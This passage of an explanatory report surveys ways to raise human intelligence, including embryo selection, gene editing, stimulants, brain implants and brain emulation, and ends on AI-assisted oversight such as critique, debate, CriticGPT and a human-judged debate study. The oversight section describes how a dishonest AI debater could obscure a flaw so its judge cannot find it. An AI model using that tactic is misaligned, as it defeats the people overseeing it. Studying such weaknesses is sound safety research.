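| The Infinitesimal, published score | 4.9% | About 3.5 points |
| Worked example above | 12% | 5.7 points |
| The Infinitesimal, best possible score | 14% | 6 points |
| Nucleus | 19% | About 7 points |
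| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 11.5 points |

Nucleus's figure of 19% includes a correction for noise in the test, so it can't be compared directly with the 14% limit for the best possible score. If Nucleus used a reliability of about 0.61, its score explains about 11.6% of the variance in raw results, which is below that limit. The same correction would raise the limit to 23% and the maximum gain to about 8 points, so the claim of 7 points is high but possible. Scores that included rare variants could do better. If they explained 40% of the variance, the best of ten would gain about 10 points.

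### How companies advertise it

Nucleus advertises 14 IQ points, which is the expected difference between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. The Infinitesimal had already objected to this kind of comparison because parents without scores would pick an average embryo, not the lowest, so selection would gain them half as much. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, whose author declares a conflict of interest, reports that Herasight claims 6 to 9 points, depending on the number of embryos.

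An average gain is also a poor guide to how any one child will turn out. If the IQs of siblings correlate at about 0.5 and a genetic score explains 19% of the variation in IQ, the sibling with the higher score would be the more intelligent one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

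No one has measured the gain in children whose parents selected them for intelligence. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, points out that most of the evidence on polygenic screening comes from modelling. Nucleus began scoring embryos in 2025, so children born after its screening are too young for a useful IQ test. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic screening "nascent and unproven" and advised clinics not to use it yet.

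Even if the companies are right, the effect on a whole country would be small. IVF accounts for about 3% of births in the United States. If every one of those children gained 7 points, the average for their generation would rise by 0.2 points, and the children would not start work until the 2040s.

### Iterated selection, chromosome selection and editing

Adding embryos has diminishing returns. With the 12% score, choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten would raise the gain only from 5.7 points to about 12. Stronger methods would make new combinations of genes instead of picking from a larger batch.

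Iterated embryo selection would repeat the selection over several generations in a laboratory. Technicians would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine those to make new embryos, and select again. Each generation would take months instead of decades. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos could add up to 65 IQ points, with later rounds adding less as useful genetic variation ran out.

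Chromosome selection would choose each of an embryo's chromosomes separately. A parent has two copies of each chromosome and passes on one, usually a mixture of the two, so an ordinary embryo gets some of the better copies and some of the worse. If technicians could put the better copy of each into one embryo, a rough calculation that ignores the mixing gives a gain of about five sibling SDs, compared with 1.54 for choosing the best of ten embryos. With the 12% score, that would be about 19 points.

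Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the person's descendants can inherit the change. Each genetic variant has a small effect, so editors would need to make many changes. If a typical edit added 0.2 points, a gain of 50 points would take 250 edits.

Editing even one gene reliably is still difficult. 24tv.ua's *Учені знайшли головний ген, який відповідає за розвиток людини* describes 2026 experiments with base editing, which changes one DNA letter without cutting both strands. A team led by Kathy Niakan at Cambridge used it to learn what a gene does by switching it off in human embryos. In about half the embryos, only some of the cells carried the edit. In work by Dieter Egli's group at Columbia, the figure was as high as 80%. A clinic can test only a few cells from an embryo, so it could not be sure what the others contained.

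Editors could avoid the problem by changing cells in a dish, checking their DNA and making an embryo only from those edited correctly. The biotechnology company eGenesis used this method to produce pigs with 69 edits, so that surgeons can transplant their kidneys into people. Most of the edits disabled copies of the same virus, which is much easier than editing 69 unrelated places in the genome. The company also had to clone the edited cells, which often fails.

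### Could selection add 50 IQ points?

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, makes the most ambitious case for these methods. He wants to create many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. He hopes they could solve AI safety problems that no one alive today can solve.

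He begins with a published score that explains just over 12% of the variance in IQ. To be cautious he uses one ninth, which gives a correlation of √(1/9) = 1/3. Moving an embryo 10 SDs up the score should therefore move the trait by about 3.3 SDs:

10 × 1/3 × 15 = 50 points

He estimates that laboratories could achieve 10 SDs in a few months for very roughly $100,000 if they learned to make cells in a dish go through meiosis, the division that shuffles genes and produces eggs and sperm. Even so, 3.3 SDs is less than half his goal, so he would need a better score or stronger selection.

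The correlation of one third has to hold within families, because selection works only through the embryo's own genes. If the score loses as much accuracy within families as Herasight's did, the gain falls to about 44 points. If the score explains 4.9% of the variance, the published figure in The Infinitesimal's assessment, the gain would be 33 points.

The calculation also assumes that effects keep adding up far beyond anything researchers have observed. By chance, fewer than one person in 10²² would have a score 10 SDs above average, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. Effects do add up fairly well within the normal range, and evidence from farm animals suggests they can keep doing so far beyond it. Selective breeding made meat chickens about four times as heavy at the same age between 1957 and 2005. But breeders did this over many generations and could discard birds that did badly.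 Many of the heavy breeds also developed weak legs and hearts.

Changes in other traits are a danger for people too. The Infinitesimal reports a genetic correlation of 0.21 between IQ and autism and of −0.25 between IQ and conscientiousness. If the scores themselves correlated at 0.21, an embryo 10 SDs above average on the intelligence score would be about two SDs above average on the autism score. Technicians could select for intelligence while holding the autism score steady, which would reduce the gain in intelligence by only about 2%. Herasight's tests on American children also found no link between a higher intelligence score and more autistic symptoms. However, technicians can only hold steady the traits that someone has measured, and a side effect too small to notice at one SD could become serious at ten.

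The hardest part is making a healthy embryo from a cell with the chosen DNA. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and some genes are active only in the copy from the mother or only in the one from the father. Cells grown in a dish often have the wrong marks, which can cause miscarriage or serious disease. Benson-Tilsen calls getting these epigenetic marks right the main bottleneck. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 cloning attempts, largely because the egg has to reset these marks and usually fails.

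Researchers have solved much of the problem in mice, but human cells are harder. In 2016 a Japanese team turned skin cells from adult mice into eggs and bred healthy pups from them, although only a few percent of the embryos survived. In 2025, scientists in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and made the eggs discard half their chromosomes. About 9% of the eggs they fertilised grew for six days, and all of those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Lab-grown eggs would also let clinics offer far more embryos for ordinary selection, which is why SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes them as a priority for Herasight.

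### Algernon's law

In Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, surgery makes a mouse and then a man brilliant, but the effect doesn't last. "Algernon's law" is the argument that simple ways to raise intelligence should have serious drawbacks. If a small change to the brain made people cleverer without such drawbacks, and clever people had more children, evolution would probably have already made it.

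The argument has several exceptions. The human brain evolved when food was often scarce, and it uses about a fifth of the energy the body burns at rest. A brain that needed more energy might have been fatal in a famine but would matter little to someone with plenty of food. People may also accept trade-offs that natural selection would work against, such as having fewer children. And harmful mutations arise in every generation faster than natural selection can remove them, so removing more of them in a laboratory could improve on nature without inventing anything new.

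Algernon's law is a weaker objection to selecting among existing genetic variants than to drugs. The body already makes the chemicals that most such drugs increase or imitate, and it could easily have evolved to make more.

### Editing the brains of adults

Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but the editing tools would have to reach a large share of the brain's neurons. The brain's blood vessels keep most large molecules from reaching those neurons. Researchers often use harmless viruses to carry the tools, but these viruses hold little genetic material and can provoke an immune response that makes repeated doses difficult.

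In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby who had a dangerous metabolic disease with a base editor designed for his own mutation. They corrected one DNA letter in cells of the liver, which easily takes up particles from the blood. Researchers have also corrected single disease mutations in many brain cells in mice. Raising intelligence this way would take hundreds of different edits in the same cells, with few mistakes.

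Even perfect edits to an adult's genes would come late, because many of the genes that affect intelligence act while the brain is growing. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that editing could raise an adult's intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. No experiment supports that estimate, since nobody has raised a healthy adult's intelligence by gene editing.

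### Drugs and brain training

People can already take stimulants to try to improve their thinking. Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined trials in which healthy adults took a single dose before mental tests. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, by 0.12. Amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale, the two improvements would be about 3 and 2 points, but the tests measured skills such as memory and sustained attention, and nobody has shown that the drugs raise general intelligence.

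Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 volunteers a stimulant or a placebo and asked them to solve a hard problem, choosing the most valuable set of items that would fit within a knapsack's weight limit. People on stimulants spent longer and tried more combinations, but they chose less well and did no better overall. A stimulant might help a tired engineer read more of a machine's output, but is less likely to help them follow a difficult argument.

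Brain training has a similar weakness. In a common exercise, the n-back, a person watches a series of letters or positions and says whether each one matches the one shown, for example, three steps earlier. People get much better at it with practice. Au and colleagues (2015) combined 20 studies and found that it also raised scores on reasoning tests by 0.24 SDs, or about 3.6 IQ points. But people who expect to improve may try harder on the second test. In studies that gave the comparison group another activity, Melby-Lervåg and colleagues (2016) found almost no benefit for reasoning. Sala and colleagues (2019) reviewed earlier meta-analyses and reached the same conclusion for brain training in general.

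Ordinary schooling has better evidence. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. Some of the gain may be in test-taking skill, and most people can't add many years of school. Still, one extra year may raise IQ as much as choosing among five embryos, and unlike embryo selection, it works for people who have already been born.

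### Consent, safety, inequality and eugenics

One objection to genetic enhancement is that children can't undo an edit, though they can reject their parents' religion or leave a school. This is a better version of the critics' objection that a child can't consent to enhancement, since no child consents to its genes and parents make many other decisions that shape a child's mind.

Selection and editing also differ in whom they could harm. If parents choose embryo A over embryo B, child A can hardly complain, because otherwise someone else would have been born. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. An edit changes an embryo that could have become a child anyway, so a mistake can leave that child worse off. Benson-Tilsen replies that designers could also choose genes for exceptional health and sanity, but this would depend on the same untested predictions as the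 gain in intelligence.

Supporters of embryo selection point out that it doesn't change DNA, so it can't introduce new mutations. It can still do harm through linked traits, or if couples who don't need IVF go through it only to select an embryo. The Infinitesimal calculates that choosing the embryo with the highest predicted education out of ten could raise the risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4.

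Cost makes inequality a concern. One woman paid Nucleus about $10,000 on top of the price of IVF, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* warns of a genetically enhanced ruling class. Governments could subsidise embryo screening, as some already do with IVF, and prices may fall. Neither would help families whose ancestry makes the scores less accurate, so a fair programme would first need much more data from those populations.

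The word "eugenics" is associated with governments that decided who could have children. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many because officials considered them feeble-minded. Defenders of embryo selection answer that parents now choose for themselves. Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, told CBS News that people already choose partners who are tall or attended prestigious universities. The bioethicist Jim Tabery replied that people can live perfectly well while short, bald and slightly below average in intelligence.

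Even without government orders, parents may feel they must select embryos because other parents do, especially if employers and universities reward relative ability. AI developers race for a similar reason, because their competitors do. Disability campaigners object that ranking embryos implies ranking people. That concern also applies to tests for disease, which many countries permit, so the disagreement is largely about which kinds of selection to allow.

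### What the law allows

Most countries that regulate embryos treat disease differently from enhancement.

| Country | Choosing embryos by predicted IQ | Using edited embryos for pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal ban | Regulators may not consider applications for trials |
| United Kingdom | Not permitted, because clinics may test only for approved serious conditions | Illegal |
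| Germany | Not permitted, because testing is limited to serious hereditary disease or a high risk of miscarriage or stillbirth | Illegal |
| China | Not permitted, because testing is limited to medical purposes | Illegal |

The American restriction on gene editing is a clause that Congress has added to the Food and Drug Administration's yearly budget since 2015, so it lapses unless Congress renews it. About 30 European countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, which forbids genetic changes intended to pass to a person's descendants.

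American companies that score embryos have few rules to follow. Live Science (2026) reports that no agreed standard exists for how accurate a score must be, and that little requires companies to reveal the studies behind their scores. Weak rules in one country also undermine stricter ones elsewhere. British patients can ask their clinic for their embryos' raw genetic data, send it to an American company for an IQ prediction, and tell the clinic which embryo they want.

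## Brain implants and brain emulation

Brain-computer interfaces connect the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. They could in principle make living adults more capable, while genetic methods require waiting for children to grow up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each co-founded a company to build these devices, partly because they think people will need them to keep up with AI. So far, the devices have mainly helped people with paralysis use computers.

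### From electrode to command

Neurons signal to one another with electrical pulses called spikes, which last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode within a fraction of a millimetre of a neuron can detect its spikes. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Musk's company Neuralink. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circle of bone from Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement.

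An implant of this kind turns brain activity into a command in four steps:

1. The electrodes pick up tiny changes in voltage, which a chip amplifies and converts into numbers.
2. Software counts the spikes at each electrode in slices of a few hundredths of a second.
3. During calibration, the user tries to move a hand in directions shown on a screen. A program called a decoder learns which spike counts go with which direction.
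4. The decoder converts new spike counts into cursor movements, and the user watches the cursor and corrects it.

Suppose one neuron fires 50 times a second when the user tries to move a cursor right and 10 times a second when they try to move it left, while a second neuron does the reverse. Subtracting the second neuron's rate from the first's gives +40 for right and −40 for left. If the neurons fire 40 and 20 times a second, the difference is +20 and the cursor moves right at half speed. Real decoders combine hundreds of signals because each one is noisy.

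For speech, surgeons place the electrodes in areas that control the lips, tongue and throat. The decoder estimates which sounds the user is trying to make, and a language model picks the most likely words. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from patterns in English rather than from the brain signals.

An electrode writes to the brain by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. Writing is harder than reading because the device has to create a pattern the brain can use, while a decoder only has to find patterns that accompany a movement. Each electrode also activates many neurons at once. Doctors have long used simple versions, such as the regular pulses that reduce tremors in Parkinson's disease. Flesher and colleagues (2021) gave a man with paralysis a robotic arm that sent touch signals to his brain, and he handled objects about twice as fast as he did without the signals.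 Nobody has written a sentence or an idea into a person's brain.

### What implants can do for patients

In May 2026, Bloomberg's Swetlitz, Rai and Tong estimated that only hundreds of people had brain implants. The table covers four American companies. Neuralink's figure is the company's own count from November, and the other three are from Bloomberg.

| Company | Position of the electrodes | People |
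|---|---|---|
| Precision Neuroscience | On the surface of the brain | More than 85 |
| Blackrock Neurotech | In the cortex | More than 55 |
| Neuralink | In the cortex | More than 30 |
| Synchron | In a blood vessel on top of the brain | 10 |

Neuralink also has permission from the US Food and Drug Administration for a "pivotal" trial, the kind companies use to support an application for approval. The trial will involve people with ALS, a disease that gradually causes paralysis (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Silverman cautions in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the agency has not approved the implant itself.

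Researchers often score cursor control in bits per second:

log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

Here *N* is the number of targets on the screen. With 36 targets, each correct selection is worth 5.1 bits. The best of three participants in a trial by Pandarinath and colleagues (2017) averaged 3.7 bits a second, which would mean one correct selection every 1.4 seconds.

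Neuralink claims much more. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's own figures, gives more than 10 bits a second for one participant and 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person with a mouse. But scores depend heavily on the test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people scored only 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second with a mouse, and 0.3 to 0.5 with Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery. Implants clearly do much better than that headband, but independent researchers would have to test Neuralink's users and mouse users on the same task to confirm that an implant can beat a mouse.

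Trials of speech implants have usually reported on one person at a time. Willett and colleagues (2023) decoded 62 words a minute from a woman with ALS, using a 125,000-word vocabulary, but got about 24% of the words wrong. Card and colleagues (2024) reached 97.5% accuracy with a vocabulary of the same size, at about 32 words a minute. Their participant, a man with ALS whom most people could no longer understand, used the system for months to talk with his family and friends. Both systems are slower than the roughly 160 words a minute that an audience can comfortably follow, so they restore part of an ability most people already have.

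### The argument for merging with AI

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes Musk as saying that people "have a bandwidth problem" because they can't communicate fast enough through their fingers. On this view, thoughts form much faster than anyone can type or speak them. If a direct connection removed the delay, a person could use an AI system almost like another part of the brain, and people would become more capable as AI improved. Mint reports that Musk presents such a connection as a way to keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go wrong.

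Altman wrote in 2017 that "the merge" between people and machines had already begun with phones, search engines and social media (Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink*, 2026). OpenAI gave a more modest reason for investing in his company, Merge Labs, saying that brain interfaces would let people interact with AI more naturally (The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*).

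Neuralink, Merge Labs and Science Corporation are building quite different devices:

- **Neuralink** puts threads into the cortex. Musk promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reports. Company documents seen by Bloomberg set a goal of 20,000 implants a year by 2031.
- **Merge Labs**, which launched in January 2026 with $252 million, wants to avoid putting implants into brain tissue. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, and has considered altering brain cells genetically so that a device can detect and change their activity more easily. The company is thinking in "decades rather than years".
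- **Science Corporation** makes PRIMA, a chip that goes under the retina and replaces lost light-sensitive cells. It is also developing a "biohybrid" device in which a layer of living neurons forms the link to the brain.

PRIMA has the best trial results of the three companies' products. Holz and colleagues (2025) tested it in people with age-related macular degeneration, and 26 of the 32 who completed a year could read at least two more lines on an eye chart. The chip restores part of a lost sense, but none of the companies has shown that an implant makes a healthy person think better.

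### Is communication the bottleneck?

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. They count only differences that matter to the task, so for typing they ignore how hard the keys are hit, which doesn't change the text. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

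The same conversion gives a rough comparison with implants, though it ignores their errors.

| Activity | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant (Willett and colleagues, 2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Accurate speech implant (Card and colleagues) | 32 | 2.7 |
| Faster speech implant (Willett and colleagues, 2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Listening to a talk | 160 | 13 |

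Zheng and Meister also list higher estimates from other studies, including 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading. The speech estimate is higher partly because the study predicted each syllable from only the one before it, while a listener can use the whole sentence and so finds fewer syllables surprising. Even by the higher estimates, people take in text at only tens of bits per second.

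To examine whether the fingers and mouth cause the low rates, Zheng and Meister consider a competition in which people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder memorised one in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Competitors spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If their hands were the main limit, studying should take much less time than turning. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

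Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, accepts the low rate given in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* but defends detailed recording. He compares it to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. He also points out that blind people want to see their children's faces, and that a spoken description is a poor substitute. These are good reasons to give patients better implants, but not evidence that more electrodes would make anyone think faster.

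The estimate leaves some room for improvement. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) notes that all the measurements come from people using their bodies, so the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings, though nobody has measured one. Jiang expects useful gains at first, as implants bypass damaged nerves and predict what users want. Returns would then diminish, because users would still have to form each thought and confirm that they meant to express it.

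### Receiving information without understanding it

A faster connection would save only the time people spend getting information in or out. Suppose an engineer takes one minute to read a page of computer code and ten minutes to work out whether it is correct. If an implant delivered the page instantly, the job would take ten minutes instead of eleven. In general, if communication takes a share *s* of the time, a faster connection can make the work at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, which is 1.1 times in this example. Ashby's general, who had too few signallers, would benefit from a better channel until messages arrived faster than he could think about them.

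Supporters of merging people with machines want knowledge to arrive already understood. MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this idea in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that screens already put information into the brain quickly. To do better, an implant would have to connect new knowledge with a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists have not worked out the "data format" in which the brain holds them.

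Jiang uses the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else to show why physical skills would be hard to transfer. The pattern would have to suit the second person's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes, all of which differ from the pianist's. An implant might make the learner's practice more efficient, but it would not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas would be easier to transfer.

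An implant could instead provide machine assistance, with an AI system doing the thinking and sending the person its conclusion. The user would have no more reason to trust the answer than someone who read it on a phone, and might find it harder to tell the machine's suggestions from their own ideas. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) models this problem by assuming that a decision is authentic only if the person's own brain does the processing that settles it. More computing power outside the brain therefore can't indefinitely raise the limit on how far a person can be augmented while still making authentic decisions. This follows almost directly from the assumption, but anyone who wants people to judge a machine for themselves has to accept a similar assumption.

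### A million connections

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen, who advocates genetic enhancement, doubts that connecting brains to computers would greatly improve creative thinking, because nobody knows what program would transform neural signals usefully. He sees more promise in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue. Long-distance wiring makes up about half of the human brain's volume but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that it matters for intelligence. Surgeons might add artificial links between distant areas of one brain, or between two people's brains.

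He estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and that a major effect within one brain would probably take more than a million. Linking two people, he thinks, might take about a hundredth as many. He is right about current implants. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, as does each of Precision's arrays. Engineers at Columbia University have built a chip with 65,536 electrodes, but it can record from only 1,024 at a time, and they have reported tests only in animals. The figure of a million is a guess. For comparison, about a million nerve fibres carry signals from each eye, and about 200 million join the two halves of the brain.

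Going from 1,024 connections to a million takes ten doublings. Stevenson and Kording (2011) found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, ten doublings would take 70 years. If companies doubled the number of connections every two years, they would still need 20 years.

More electrodes also do more damage. Benson-Tilsen says current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. A rigid electrode 1.5 mm long and 0.05 mm thick takes up about 0.003 cubic millimetres, enough space for roughly 90 neurons, but typically records only a few. A million such electrodes would displace about three cubic centimetres of tissue. Neurons can survive being pushed aside, but electrodes also tear small blood vessels, and scar tissue can form around the electrodes and weaken the signal. Neuralink uses thinner, flexible threads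 to reduce the harm. Some of Arbaugh's threads pulled out of his brain after surgery, although the company says changes to its method improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants.

Living neurons might connect to the brain with less damage. A patent that Neuralink received in November 2026 describes laying lab-grown neurons on the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes that the patent's inventors include Max Hodak and Alan Mardinly, who left Neuralink to found Science Corporation. The grafted cells would have to survive and form useful connections, and they would be very hard to remove afterwards.

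Ultrasound would avoid surgery. The start-up Aleph claims in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, while ultrasound could record a million separate points through the skull. But ultrasound measures blood flow, which lags behind neural activity by seconds, and each point averages over thousands of neurons. Aleph has produced a detailed image of blood vessels in a living person's brain but has not yet shown that it can decode thoughts this way.

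### Copying a brain into software

Brain emulation would reproduce a whole brain in a computer. Researchers would first preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software would trace every neuron and connection through the images. Researchers would write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and run them all together. If the copy thought like the original person, researchers could speed it up, duplicate it or test improvements on it.

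The best results come from the fruit fly. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Shiu and colleagues (2024) used it to build a working model. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model predicted which other neurons would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions tested. The model treats all neurons as basically alike and can't learn, so it reproduces some reflexes but not a fly's whole mental life.

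A wiring map can also miss important signals. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. When Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated its neurons one at a time, the responses often differed from what the map predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond their direct connections. Benson-Tilsen raises a similar problem for people. Scientists understand some of what a neuron does within a second, but they know very little about the slower changes he considers necessary for thinking.

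The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) needed 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes) to store images of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need about 1.7 billion terabytes for the images alone.

Partial success could help AI developers more than it helped people. If researchers discovered how the brain learns from so few examples, developers could use the method in ordinary AI systems long before anyone could copy a person faithfully. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same worry about brain implants, because a half-understood "data format" might be useful to AI researchers first. An imperfect copy could itself be dangerous. It would not have to fit inside a skull, so its owners could enlarge it, and errors in modelling the parts of the brain that shape motives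 could distort its values. Researchers could read every number inside it, but as with current neural networks, they might not understand what the numbers meant.

### Privacy, dependence and pressure to adopt

An implant may pick up thoughts that its user never meant to share. Kunz and colleagues (2025) decoded imagined speech from people with implants in the motor cortex, and at best got about three in four words right. They could also detect some of the numbers that participants counted silently, even though they hadn't asked them to say anything. As a safeguard, they made the decoder ignore imagined speech until the user thought of a password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time. The password protects users from accidental disclosure, but not from a company that keeps the raw recordings.

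Companies would have reasons to keep brain data. Advertisers currently infer people's wants from their behaviour, and the ethicist Marcello Ienca told Mint that brain data would let advertisers look "straight into the source". A device that can also write to the brain might influence what the user wants. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, but those laws mainly govern what companies may do with the data, and a user who depends on an implant can't easily refuse the maker's terms.

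Patients can also lose support for a device that is still in their bodies. Zheng and Meister point out that major makers of retinal implants went out of business and left patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. One of them, the American company Second Sight, had sold implants to about 350 people. PRIMA survived only because Science Corporation bought it from an insolvent French company. Someone who relied on an implant for work would face the same risk whenever its maker raised prices, changed the software or stopped repairs, and replacing the implant would require surgery.

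*Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) includes autonomy and inequality among the concerns about enhancing healthy people. The two are connected because, as with embryo selection, an advantage for some people would pressure others to follow, which in this case would mean having brain surgery. Parents may also want implants for their children. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, has said he wants to delay having children until implants can enhance them while their brains are still developing. Neuralink's head surgeon, Matthew MacDougall, has suggested that the technology may not work as Wang imagines.

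## Using machines to help people judge machines

No implant yet makes a healthy person think better, but anyone can ask one AI system to check another. Erler and Müller (2025) point out in *AI as IA* that a calculator produces the right answer to a multiplication without making its user better at arithmetic. An AI assistant might similarly help people judge a machine that they still don't understand.

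Assistance works because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding a factor of 8,051 by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A machine can do the search and leave the check to a person.

However, confirming a fault that someone has pointed out is much easier than ruling out all faults. If a reader is told that line 40 of a program divides by zero, they can confirm it in seconds, but they have to go through every line to confirm that the program has no errors.

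### Critique, debate and decomposition

In critique, one model lists possible faults in another model's answer, and a person decides which are real. Unlike the prover-verifier games described earlier, this doesn't require changing how the model that answers writes. In OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who saw a model's critiques found more flaws than people who worked alone.

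In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable models defend different answers and a judge picks the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Ideally, the debaters narrow their disagreement to a point small enough for the judge to check directly.

Suppose a model claims that 1,024 invoices add up to $500,000, and its opponent disagrees. The model has to give a total for each half of the pile. The opponent picks a half whose total it disputes, and the model splits that half again. After ten rounds only one invoice is left, and the judge reads it. The judge has done ten additions, while adding up the whole pile would have taken 1,023.

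This works only if the opponent can tell which half contains the error. A dishonest debater could make an argument so tangled that its opponent suspects a flaw but can't locate it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and some have designed more complicated forms of debate to reduce it.

Decomposition splits a hard question into parts that a person can check. To check the sentence "The Danish physicist Niels Bohr won a Nobel Prize in 1922", a person can look up his nationality, his profession and the prize separately. Small errors add up if there are many parts. Someone who judges each of 100 parts correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting them all right, if the errors are independent. Some faults, such as a contradiction between two chapters of a report, appear only when the parts are compared.

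### AI-written critiques of computer code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested critique on programming tasks. To get programs with known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. Contractors then rated critiques of this code, and the researchers used the ratings to train a model called CriticGPT to write critiques.

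Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience with the programming language, reviewed the code without help. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred AI-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more false reports. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false reports.

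The researchers also used a version of the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic evidently helped people find faults that the first contractor had missed, though the critiques may also have made some reviewers too willing to mark answers down.

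The code in these tests was short and fit in a single file. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs that spread across many parts of a program, which are harder to point to and explain. Such bugs matter more in 2026, when AI systems write whole programs.

### Debates before human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct false beliefs. Their 507 participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange about them and chose again. In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single copy defended one statement, which was false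 half the time, and participants could ask it questions.

Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The starting figures were low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the subject. Judges who had read a debate were still wrong 42.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

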